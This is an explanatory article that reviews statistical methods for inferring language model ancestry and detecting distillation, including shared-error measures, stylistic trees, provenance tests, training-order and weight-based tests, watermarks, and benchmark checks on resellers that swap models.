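Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both had missed. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard whose questions have four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

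Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. A tester who treated any agreement above chance as a sign of descent would therefore conclude that almost all language models are related. Tempting wrong options could explain the entire Helm average. If one option on each question drew about three quarters of the wrong answers, unrelated models would agree 60% of the time.

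Kim and colleagues also estimated which characteristics of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points and having the same base architecture about 8. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more. This makes it harder to infer lineage from agreement among the most accurate models, whose ancestry people most want to know.

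Extreme agreement is still informative. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, as expected if Meta built the vision model from a related text model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the American company Writer, agreed on 99.87%. Both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of Helm's total, and gave different answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Tempting wrong options can hardly produce such close agreement, but it does not show whether one model derives from the other, both services ran the same model, or the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice.

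### Correcting for accuracy

Researchers have tried to build a measure that takes some of this into account. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. It compares the agreement between two models with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

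The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that hesitate between the same options count as more alike than two that merely end up with the same answer. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

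where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 is the maximum.

CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for some wrong options being more tempting than others. In the example of the two unrelated models, if we give each chosen answer a probability of 1, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The models are both right on 760 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 86, so c_obs is about 0.846. CAPA is then 0.55, far above zero, even though the models are unrelated.

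Goel and colleagues designed the measure to study whether models can supervise one another, not to trace ancestry. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not explain this trend, since similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. Tempting wrong options could still explain it, because they can occur at any level of difficulty.

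Comparing only models from different developers also does not rule out every kind of descent, because two companies may have trained on answers from the same third model or on the same public dataset. The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned as assistants, and Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have used similar fine-tuning data.

One of the study's smaller comparisons shows that fine-tuning can hide a family resemblance between models. It used two 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 models, one a standard transformer and the other built on the Mamba architecture. Before fine-tuning as assistants, the two Falcons were more similar to each other (0.062) than either was to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or a Mistral model (0.042 at most). Among the assistant versions, the two Falcons scored 0.111 with each other, but the standard Falcon scored 0.173 with Llama and 0.158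 with Mistral. Judged by these scores, the standard Falcon's closest relative would have been a model from another company. However, the comparison tests shared origins only in a broad sense, because the two Falcons have different architectures and could not have started from identical weights.

Gorbett and colleagues' more recent figures also suggest that family matters less than people assume. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

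p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the researchers found an average ρ of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Against so much variation, a difference of one point is of little use for deciding whether a particular pair is related.

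In the worked example, each model misses 20% of the questions (p = 0.2), including 16% that both miss. The same formula gives ρ = 0.75 for these shared misses, twice the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between real related models.

Models can appear to share an error when the test question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of these cases, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so the models agreed because their answer was right or at least as good as the key's. Flawed questions are rare, but they produce the unanimous, surprising "errors" that look most like evidence of copying.

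### Favourite phrases and family trees

Style is the finest level of comparison, and it needs only text, so it suits models whose developers say little about their training. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* describes a method developed by Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench language model tests. "Slop" means the stock phrases of machine writing. Paech has each model write creative pieces and profiles the words and phrases it uses unusually often. He then uses a program that biologists use to work out how species are related to arrange the models in a tree based on their profiles.

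DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025. The new version was close to Google's Gemini models in Paech's tree, where the earlier one had been close to OpenAI's. The blog post concludes that DeepSeek had probably started generating its training text with Gemini instead of OpenAI's models.

That is a reasonable suspicion. Unlike most stylistic comparisons, this one is between two versions of the same product, so the developer and probably much of the training material stayed the same. American agencies later named Gemini among DeepSeek's alleged teacher models, but they did not tie this to the May update. The phrases could also have come from a dataset that someone else generated with Gemini and DeepSeek bought or downloaded, or from newer web pages containing more of Gemini's writing.

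Models also converge on the same phrases. Many now use the once-distinctive name "Elara" in fantasy stories. The post suggests that models will sound alike if their developers share datasets or generate data with the same models. Two models can therefore resemble each other because both learned from a third, even if neither learned from the other.

The tree itself can be misleading, because a tree-building program returns a tree whatever data it receives. A simple version works like this:

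1. Calculate the distance between every pair of models.
2. Join the two that are closest and treat them as a single group.
3. Recalculate the distances from that group to everything else.
4. Repeat until only one group remains.

Three models that different companies trained separately might have distances of 0.50 between A and B, 0.52 between A and C, and 0.53 between B and C. The program joins A and B first and draws a branch point above them, which a biologist would read as a common ancestor, although none exists. The program would also draw a tree from random numbers. A tester can guard against noise by repeating the procedure on different samples of text to see whether the same branches return, but two unrelated models with similar training data may well be joined every time.

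Trees also assume that each species has one parent. A model can have a base from one developer and several teachers from others, and Meta's Glimmer has still more kinds of connection, but a tree can show only one of them. Most such trees don't show direction either, so they can place R1 beside Gemini without showing which borrowed from the other. In this case, people infer the direction from other facts, such as which model came out first.

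Bradley built a similar tree from shared wrong answers, and it recovered some real groups, including Anthropic's models and most of the Llama family. But its shape depended on the method used to join the models. One method gave clear clusters, while another gave vaguer ones and suggested that closed models differed from each other much more than open ones did. Bradley therefore recommends reading the tree only qualitatively. Llama 3 70B Instruct also stood apart from all 36 other models, including Llama 3 70B, the model Meta made it from, so a tester who relied on shared errors would have missed one of the plainest cases of descent in the set.

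### Scoring whole answers

Another approach is to have a language model judge how similar two answers are. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, put the same requests to a dozen models and had a judge compare each answer with the one from GPT-4o. The judge considered style, logical structure and content, and gave a score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (almost identical). For comparison, the researchers also calculated how many pairs of adjacent words the answers had in common:

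| Model | Judge's score | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.24 | 0.269 |

Lee and colleagues interpret a high score as a high degree of distillation. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max are heavily distilled from GPT-4o, and Llama is less so. But the other measure, overlap in word pairs, gives different results. DeepSeek's overlap is almost the same as Llama's, and Phi-4's is higher than that of an earlier version of GPT-4o.

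To validate the score, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. On one set of requests, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This confirms that training a model to imitate certain answers makes its answers more similar to them, as expected when the test uses the same requests as the training. It does not show that a model with a score of 4.1 must have trained on GPT-4o's answers. Two developers who both want clear answers with headings and short lists may produce similar assistants. To show that a score of 4.1 is suspicious, the researchers would need to compare it with the score of a similar model whose developer had certainly never used GPT-4o's text.

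### A map of 1,018 models

Probabilities allow a more exact comparison than phrases do. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, took 10,000 short texts and calculated the logarithm of the probability that each of 1,018 open models gave to each text. Every model thus gets a list of 10,000 numbers, which serves as its coordinates on a map. The researchers first subtract each model's average and then each text's average, so that a model does not stand out merely because it predicts all text well, or a text because every model finds it easy. If q_i and q_j are the adjusted lists for two models and N is the number of texts, then

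‖q_i − q_j‖² / N ≈ 2 × KL divergence

so the distance on the map approximates the same measure of difference that Meta used when it trained Glimmer to match its teacher.

The map captures many real relationships. Judging by their names, nearly all of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B are versions of Llama 3. The closest is a re-uploaded copy at a distance of about 0.000005 bits per byte of text, and the tenth is a fine-tuned version at 0.33.

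But models also group together by subject. CodeGemma 2B is a programming model that Google built on its Gemma family. Its ten nearest neighbours are all programming models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Salesforce, and none is a Gemma. A tester who looked only at the order of the neighbours would name the wrong family. The distances are a reason to doubt the match, because even the nearest neighbour is at 2.46, much further than any of Llama's ten.

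In another case, which is harder to explain away, the map places a model closer to one with separate weights than to its own descendant. The nearest neighbour of DeepSeek's 7B base model, at a distance of 0.194, is DeepSeek's 16B mixture-of-experts base, which has a different architecture and its own weights but probably learned from similar text. The chat version that DeepSeek made from the 7B model is almost twice as far away, at 0.364.

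Most closed products would not appear on such a map, because their interfaces do not return the probability the model assigns to a supplied text.

### Strangers closer than relatives

The DeepSeek case illustrates the strongest objection to all these methods: models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than models that are actually related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in an appendix using Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI whose history is known. EleutherAI trained Pythia-1.4B on a public collection of text called the Pile, and trained Pythia-1.4B-deduped on the same collection with the duplicates removed. Neither model started from the other's weights.

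Kuditipudi and colleagues applied a method that other researchers had proposed. It gives two models the same opening passages, counts how often they produce the same tokens, and compares the result with that of a set of unrelated reference models:

| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Derived from it? | Share of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A first fine-tuned version | Yes | 0.821 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | No | 0.798 |
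| A second fine-tuned version | Yes | 0.771 |
| Ten models from other families | No | 0.488 to 0.645 |

The independent model matched Pythia-1.4B more closely than one of Pythia's real descendants did. Its similarity score was more than four standard deviations above the average for the ten reference models. Taken at face value, this means two unrelated models would be this similar by chance in about 1 in 100,000 cases, so the test would have classified the two as related with high confidence.

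The appendix also discusses another method, which compares responses to specially written prompts. Its inventors' results show a similarity of 0.70 between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B, higher than between version 0.1 and any model fine-tuned from it. But Kuditipudi and colleagues regard the two Mistral models as independent of each other.

The test failed because it used the wrong comparison group, and more questions would not fix that. It judged Pythia-1.4B-deduped's similarity against a baseline of models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, which had learned from different text. Pythia was unusually similar by that standard because of its training on the Pile. A tester needs to know whether two models are more alike than unrelated models with the same kind of training would be.

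The best reply to the objection is therefore to choose better reference models. A tester can look for unrelated models that match the suspect in size, age, type of training data and amount of fine-tuning, and then calculate

excess = s(suspect, source) − average of s(reference, source)

where s is whatever measure of similarity the tester prefers. This deals with general capability, tempting options, flawed questions and common phrases together, since all of them should raise the similarity of the reference models just as much. With a few models like Pythia-1.4B-deduped in the reference set, a similarity of 0.80 would look ordinary and the false alarm would disappear.

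Matching the reference models more closely reduces false positives, but it also makes a test based on overall similarity miss more of the true relatives. If 0.80 is ordinary for unrelated models, the real descendant at 0.771 no longer stands out, and only the one at 0.821 might. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that similar data cannot produce, such as those left by the order in which a developer happened to present the training examples. Tests based on these traces can have controlled error rates.

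Good reference models may also be impossible to find for the cases in dispute. To test whether Kimi learned from Claude, an investigator would want a model about as capable as Kimi, trained at about the same time on similar text, whose developer had certainly not used Claude's answers. Models from the other leading Chinese developers are doubtful controls because of the American agencies' accusations. American models are not clearly better, because their training data, which developers seldom publish, may include Claude's answers from the web and probably has a different mix of Chinese and English text. Testing whether an American model had learned from Qwen would present the same difficulty.

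### Catching a swapped model

Benchmark scores are much more useful for checking whether a service runs the model it advertises than for inferring lineage. The tester can compare the service's score with the official model's, which should be about the same wherever the model runs. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would seldom move a score of 84% by more than two or three points.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on resellers. They identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found these services in 187 research papers. They audited three of the services, comparing eight models on each with the official versions.

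The largest gap was on MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through all three resellers. It also scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers on a legal test. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower than the official one on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Gaps this large show that the resellers' customers were not getting the official service's performance.

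Zhang and colleagues also used a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen prompts to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of model and reseller, 11 failed. All three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, although their MedQA scores had collapsed. The scores do not show why. The resellers may have used different settings, cut answers short or switched models between the two tests. The three services had nearly identical results, which may reflect a common cause, but the researchers could not establish one.

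Similar benchmark scores can also hide a swap. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. In the researchers' own tests, the real Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 44.6% for the official GPT-4o-mini. A customer who checked only that benchmark would probably not have noticed the swap. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. A tester therefore needs several benchmarks, including hard ones, and should compare individual answers as well as totals.

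A similar check could help test Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. Kimi's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same questions on a private copy and on Moonshot's service, then compare the scores. But if Moonshot forwarded only a small share of requests, the average score would barely change. The check also helps little with a product like Composer 2, whose maker trained the base model to behave differently. One would expect a gap between Composer 2 and plain Kimi K2.5 whether the two models were related or not.

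## Statistical tests of descent

A statistical test of descent starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that two models are unrelated. The tester calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a similarity at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A tester who declares a match only when the p-value is below 0.01 should wrongly match about 1% of pairs of unrelated models, provided that the calculation describes unrelated models correctly. A calculation that describes them incorrectly can produce false matches, such as the one between the two independent Pythia models.

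Some tests avoid this problem by using something that a developer chose at random, such as the order of the training examples or a secret key. The rest are calibrated on examples of unrelated models, so their error rates hold only for models like those examples.

### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposed the test that gave wrong results on the Pythia models. It is meant to detect whether a suspect model was made by fine-tuning a particular source model or altering it in another inexpensive way, and it needs only text from each model. The tester sends both models the same short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", and counts how often their next tokens agree. The tester declares descent only if the suspect agrees with the source significantly more often than with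 each of several reference models. The test has no fixed threshold for agreement because a lightly fine-tuned model will match its base much more often than a heavily fine-tuned one.

The test found 80–90% of the related pairs in two collections totaling over 600 models, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were actually related. The models were small, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters.

The p-values in this test account for the chance that another set of prompts would have given a different result, but not for a poor choice of reference models, as in the Pythia case. There, the gap between the independent twin and the closest reference model is nearly eight times its standard error with 1,000 prompts and would be about fifteen times with 4,000, so more prompts would only have made the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues themselves warn that similar training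 data can produce false positives and that extensive further training can hide a real relationship.

Zhang and colleagues designed Stemma to get more evidence from each question. On 40 multiple-choice questions they selected for this purpose, a fine-tuned Qwen model agreed with its base model 39 times and with an unrelated model 10 times. On random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

To select the 40 questions, the researchers gave the source model 3,000 questions from MMLU, rotating the answer options so that each appeared in every position. They kept a question only if the source model chose the same wrong option almost regardless of its position, preferred it by a clear margin, and made a mistake that an unrelated background model seldom made. The last condition removes many of the tempting wrong options that make unrelated models look alike. The suspect model then answers each question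 with the options in four different arrangements, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's choices. The tester needs the source model's token probabilities, which anyone can obtain for an open-weight model, but only text from the suspect.

The researchers tested each of 14 source models against 55 others, for a total of 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs passed, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the test by Nikolić and colleagues.

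Much of that difference came from formatting. The researchers had queried many of the source models with plain text but the suspect models through a chat template, which adds markers around the user's message. When they used plain text throughout, the older test ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma did, although Stemma still detected more of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The mismatched condition is the realistic one, because a closed product normally puts its own template around whatever the customer types. In a further trial with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate.

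The 1% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only about seven of the benchmark's 672 unrelated pairs, and those pairs are not independent, since they all come from the same 56 models. It was measured on this benchmark and could be quite different for two frontier models trained on similar data. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The related pairs included merged, compressed and distilled models as well as fine-tuned ones, so a match does not identify the kind of relationship. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation.

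### The order of the training data

A language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier on. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test whether a suspect descends from a particular training run:

1. The upstream developer takes a random sample of its training examples and looks up when its model saw each one.
2. It obtains the probability that the suspect gives to each example.
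3. It divides this by the probability under an unrelated reference model, so that the results do not mainly reflect which texts are easy to predict.
4. It calculates how closely the ranking of these ratios follows the order of training.

The last step uses *Spearman's rank correlation*. If dᵢ is the difference between an example's two ranks and n is the number of examples, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

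which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose there are five examples, which the upstream model saw in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the suspect's ratios rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks are off by one, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The p-value is the probability that a random order would give a correlation at least as high as the one observed. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders. If the suspect has no connection with the training run, the developer was equally likely to have used any of them. Eight of these orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07.

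This p-value is exact because the test uses the developer's own random shuffling as its standard of comparison, so the tester need not guess how similar unrelated models are. Training on the same text does not cause false positives either. If two models learn from the same documents in separately shuffled orders, one model's order should not correlate with the other's probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues confirmed this with the larger Pythia-6.9B and the version of it trained on deduplicated data. The order of the deduplicated version's training data correlated clearly with that version's probabilities but not with those of Pythia-6.9B.

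The real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of ρ measured on n examples is roughly ρ√n standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero, which is indistinguishable from chance, but with a million examples it is ten.

The researchers applied the test to 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their average loss per token was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models, a rise in perplexity from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Six models with no connection to the tested Pythia runs all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

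The trace also survives extensive further pre-training. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data. When the researchers tested the final version against the order of that first pass, the p-value was still below 0.0001. This suggests that the test could work on products such as Composer 2, whose maker trained the base model extensively, although nobody has published such a test. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the deduplicated data, according to its documentation, but its probabilities follow the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

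The main obstacle is that the tester needs the upstream developer's ordered record of its training data. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute published theirs for Pythia and OLMo, but most open-weight developers release only the weights. Moonshot could presumably run the test on Composer 2, but an outsider could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

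The suspect's interface may also be a problem, because few closed products report the probability of a text that the customer supplies. The researchers therefore tried estimating it by giving the model the beginning of a text and checking whether it produced the right next token. Even one attempt per text gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B, but this took 3 million texts, and the model was a plain text predictor tested against its own training data. They estimated that a full test would cost $179 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. By their method of calculation, that is 56 million short requests, which a provider would probably notice.

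One version of the test requires no queries, only text that the suspect model generated. The upstream developer retrains copies of its own model on reshuffled data from the last phase of training, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original than under the copies. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014. However, in experiments with much smaller models, fine-tuning easily weakened this version of the test.

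### When an auditor has the weights

An auditor who can inspect a suspect model's weights has better evidence than the model's answers can provide. A model's weights are set to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers remain afterward. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models began from separate random starting points. Under some assumptions about architecture and training, the test's p-values are exact regardless of the training data. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models. Another version, without exact p-values, can find individual parts that two models share, and it still works if someone has retrained single layers from scratch.

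These tests do not detect distillation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts a student model and its teacher as independent if their weights started from different random numbers, even if the student learned entirely from the teacher's answers. Researchers could check whether Muse Spark 1.2 started from Qwen's weights, for example, but a negative result would not contradict Bloomberg's report that Meta had distilled Qwen.

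To test a closed model, an auditor would need access to the model's weights. The auditor could publish the result without revealing them, so a company could show that it trained its model from scratch, or a regulator could check the company's account of the model's origins, with little commercial risk.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

To test for distillation from a model's behaviour, one might measure how well the suspect predicts each possible teacher's answers. The trouble is that some teachers write more predictable text than others. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, deal with this by comparing the suspect with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the suspect from before the alleged distillation. They ask how much better the suspect has become at predicting each teacher:

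score = loss under the reference − loss under the suspect

*Loss* here is the average of −log p over the tokens of the teacher's answer, so a lower loss means better prediction. An invented example with two possible teachers shows why the subtraction matters:

| Possible teacher | Loss under the reference | Loss under the suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

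The suspect model predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did its earlier version. Since then, it has improved more at predicting A's answers, so A is more likely to be its teacher.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained four small models on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students whose scores on mathematics tests improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the suspect's loss without the reference was far less accurate, and never identified the teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released models known to have learned from R1's answers.

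In all these trials, however, the tester knew that one of the candidates was the teacher. In a real dispute, the true teacher may be missing from the list, or there may have been no distillation, and some candidate will still come first. The researchers therefore also test the *margin*, the gap between the best and second-best average scores (0.20 in the example). It must be significantly above a threshold, which they set using students whose teachers they know.

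Suppose the threshold is 0.067, one of the values they obtained, and the margin varies across 200 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test statistic is then

t = (0.20 − 0.067) / (0.5 / √200) ≈ 3.8

for a p-value of about 0.0001. With ten candidates, the researchers multiply this by nine, because they picked the best candidate after seeing the scores. They also require a significant result, with the same teacher in first place, on both of two separate sets of prompts.

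This stricter test detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama 3.3 70B. With the true teacher removed from the list, the test produced no false positives when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they used only students of different teachers, it identified the wrong model in five of 19 cases (26%). Rawat and colleagues therefore conclude that the threshold is less reliable for unfamiliar teachers. A tester investigating a secret distillation campaign would often be dealing with an unfamiliar teacher.

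The method has two other requirements that limit its use against closed models. The tester needs the suspect's token probabilities for text it did not write, and the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its answers, the method failed on all seven public models. Developers of closed reasoning models usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the method is weakest when the suspected teacher is one of these models, which matter most in the current disputes.

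### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call the results preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions.

The clearest case involves two Chinese developers. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 between them, in January. When the preview was the reference, R1 ranked first among the possible teachers of QwQ-32B on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. Because the reference is closely related to QwQ-32B and the release dates fit, this is reasonable evidence that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on text from R1 or a very similar model. Doing so would hardly have been improper, since DeepSeek had published R1's weights for others to use.

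For R1 itself, the candidates near the top were OpenAI's closed model o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Because o1 uses unusual typographic characters more often than most models, the researchers used them as a further test for its influence. They scored o1's answers twice, once as written and once with every unusual character replaced by a code. If a suspect model has learned o1's habits, the replacement should increase the difficulty of predicting the text noticeably more for the suspect than for the reference model. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four students the researchers had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.04 for models not expected to have learned from o1.

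The figure for DeepSeek's R1 is not really comparable with those for the four students, because the references were different. Each student was compared with the same model just before it saw o1's answers, whereas R1 was compared with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model that had only been pre-trained. The choice of reference can change the gap a great deal. For GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the gap was 0.83 with one reference and 0.32 with another. In a separate experiment with Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, the method always identified the right teacher when the reference was an assistant and never when it was a model that had only been pre-trained. The R1 result therefore justifies little more than suspicion of DeepSeek.

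The test of GPT-OSS lacked a good reference because OpenAI had released no similar earlier open model. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, which is many generations older. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. The researchers regard this result, which would imply that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese model, as highly uncertain. They point out that R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, which would be a natural teacher for another OpenAI model. Because o1 conceals its full reasoning, the method would underestimate its influence. Anyone who rejects the GPT-OSS result because of its poor reference should also be cautious about the R1 result, which has a weaker form of the same problem.

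One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, and gifts from OpenAI helped pay for the study. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it had an interest in the R1 result. The paper also reports a result about OpenAI's own model that the company would not have welcomed. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

All three cases rest on the assumption that the suspect had at most one teacher among the candidates and learned from it in the last stage of training. But developers may use several teachers at several stages, or have one model rewrite another's answers. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their method would then identify as the teacher. They did not test Kimi. A test of Kimi for traces of Claude could use an older Kimi model as the reference, but if Moonshot had already trained that older model on Claude's answers, much of the difference would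 disappear.

### Watermarks and secret keys

A developer can prepare in advance to detect distillation by watermarking its model's answers. When several next tokens are about equally suitable, a secret key influences which one the model picks. This leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but that someone with the key can find. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. Such detection is becoming practical because, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. The watermark came too late to help with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

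Chang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed a way to find the trace using only text from the suspect:

1. The teacher's owner has the teacher answer a set of prompts with the real key, and then with each of 999 *decoy* keys that it has never used in public.
2. It calculates in which direction each set of answers would push the weights of a small unmarked model if someone trained that model on them.
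3. It does the same with the suspect's answers to other prompts.
4. It removes the directions that answers from ordinary, unmarked models have in common, since these reflect the subject and general writing habits.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (M + 1)

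so a real key in first place among 999 decoys gives p = 0.001. The reasoning is the same as for shuffled training data. The owner drew all the keys at random in the same way, so a suspect that has never seen the watermarked text has no reason to favour the real one. A similar style or similar training data should not produce a match, because the same teacher wrote the text for every key.

Researchers trained 1,200 student models from 24 starting models on a watermarked teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older method, which counts the tokens that the watermark key favours, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The students had at most 8.2 billion parameters.

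The researchers also checked how often the method gives false matches. They tested 43 ordinary models at three sampling temperatures, or 129 cases, treating each of the 1,000 keys as the real one. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the typical key gave false matches in 4.3% of cases, so the rate is about right on average. But one key in 20 gave false matches in about 12% of cases or more, and the worst did so in 23% to 26%, depending on the type of watermark. If every key had a true false-positive rate of 5%, chance alone would seldom push even the worst of the 1,000 above 13.5%.

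The exact guarantee on false accusations is an average over all the keys a developer might have drawn. A developer draws one key and uses it against every suspect, so a bad key will keep producing false accusations at a higher rate. A careful developer would test its key on many models known to be innocent before accusing anyone. It should also commit to the key in advance, because a developer who could choose among many old keys after seeing the results would eventually find one that matched.

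A negative result is weak evidence against descent, because the test often misses watermarked text that made up only a small part of the training data. Some kinds of later training also make the trace hard to see in the model's answers, even though it remains in the weights. The test questions also need to match the subject of the watermarked training data. With the easiest watermark to detect and a 1% threshold, the method detected all the student models trained on mathematics when it used similar mathematics problems, but only 5% of them when it used programming tasks.

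### One suspect, a hundred candidates

People who investigate a closed product seldom have a single source in mind. They compare it with every open-weight model that might be its base, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 100 unrelated candidates is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

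or 63%. A match that would be convincing for a single candidate named in advance is thus more likely than not to turn up by accident in a search through 100.

False matches remain a problem even when the list includes the true source. With Stemma's measured detection rate of 87.8% at a 1% false positive rate, a search through one true source and 99 unrelated models would produce on average 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so slightly fewer than half of all matches would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a search for descendants of one open model, such as Kimi, among 100 closed products.

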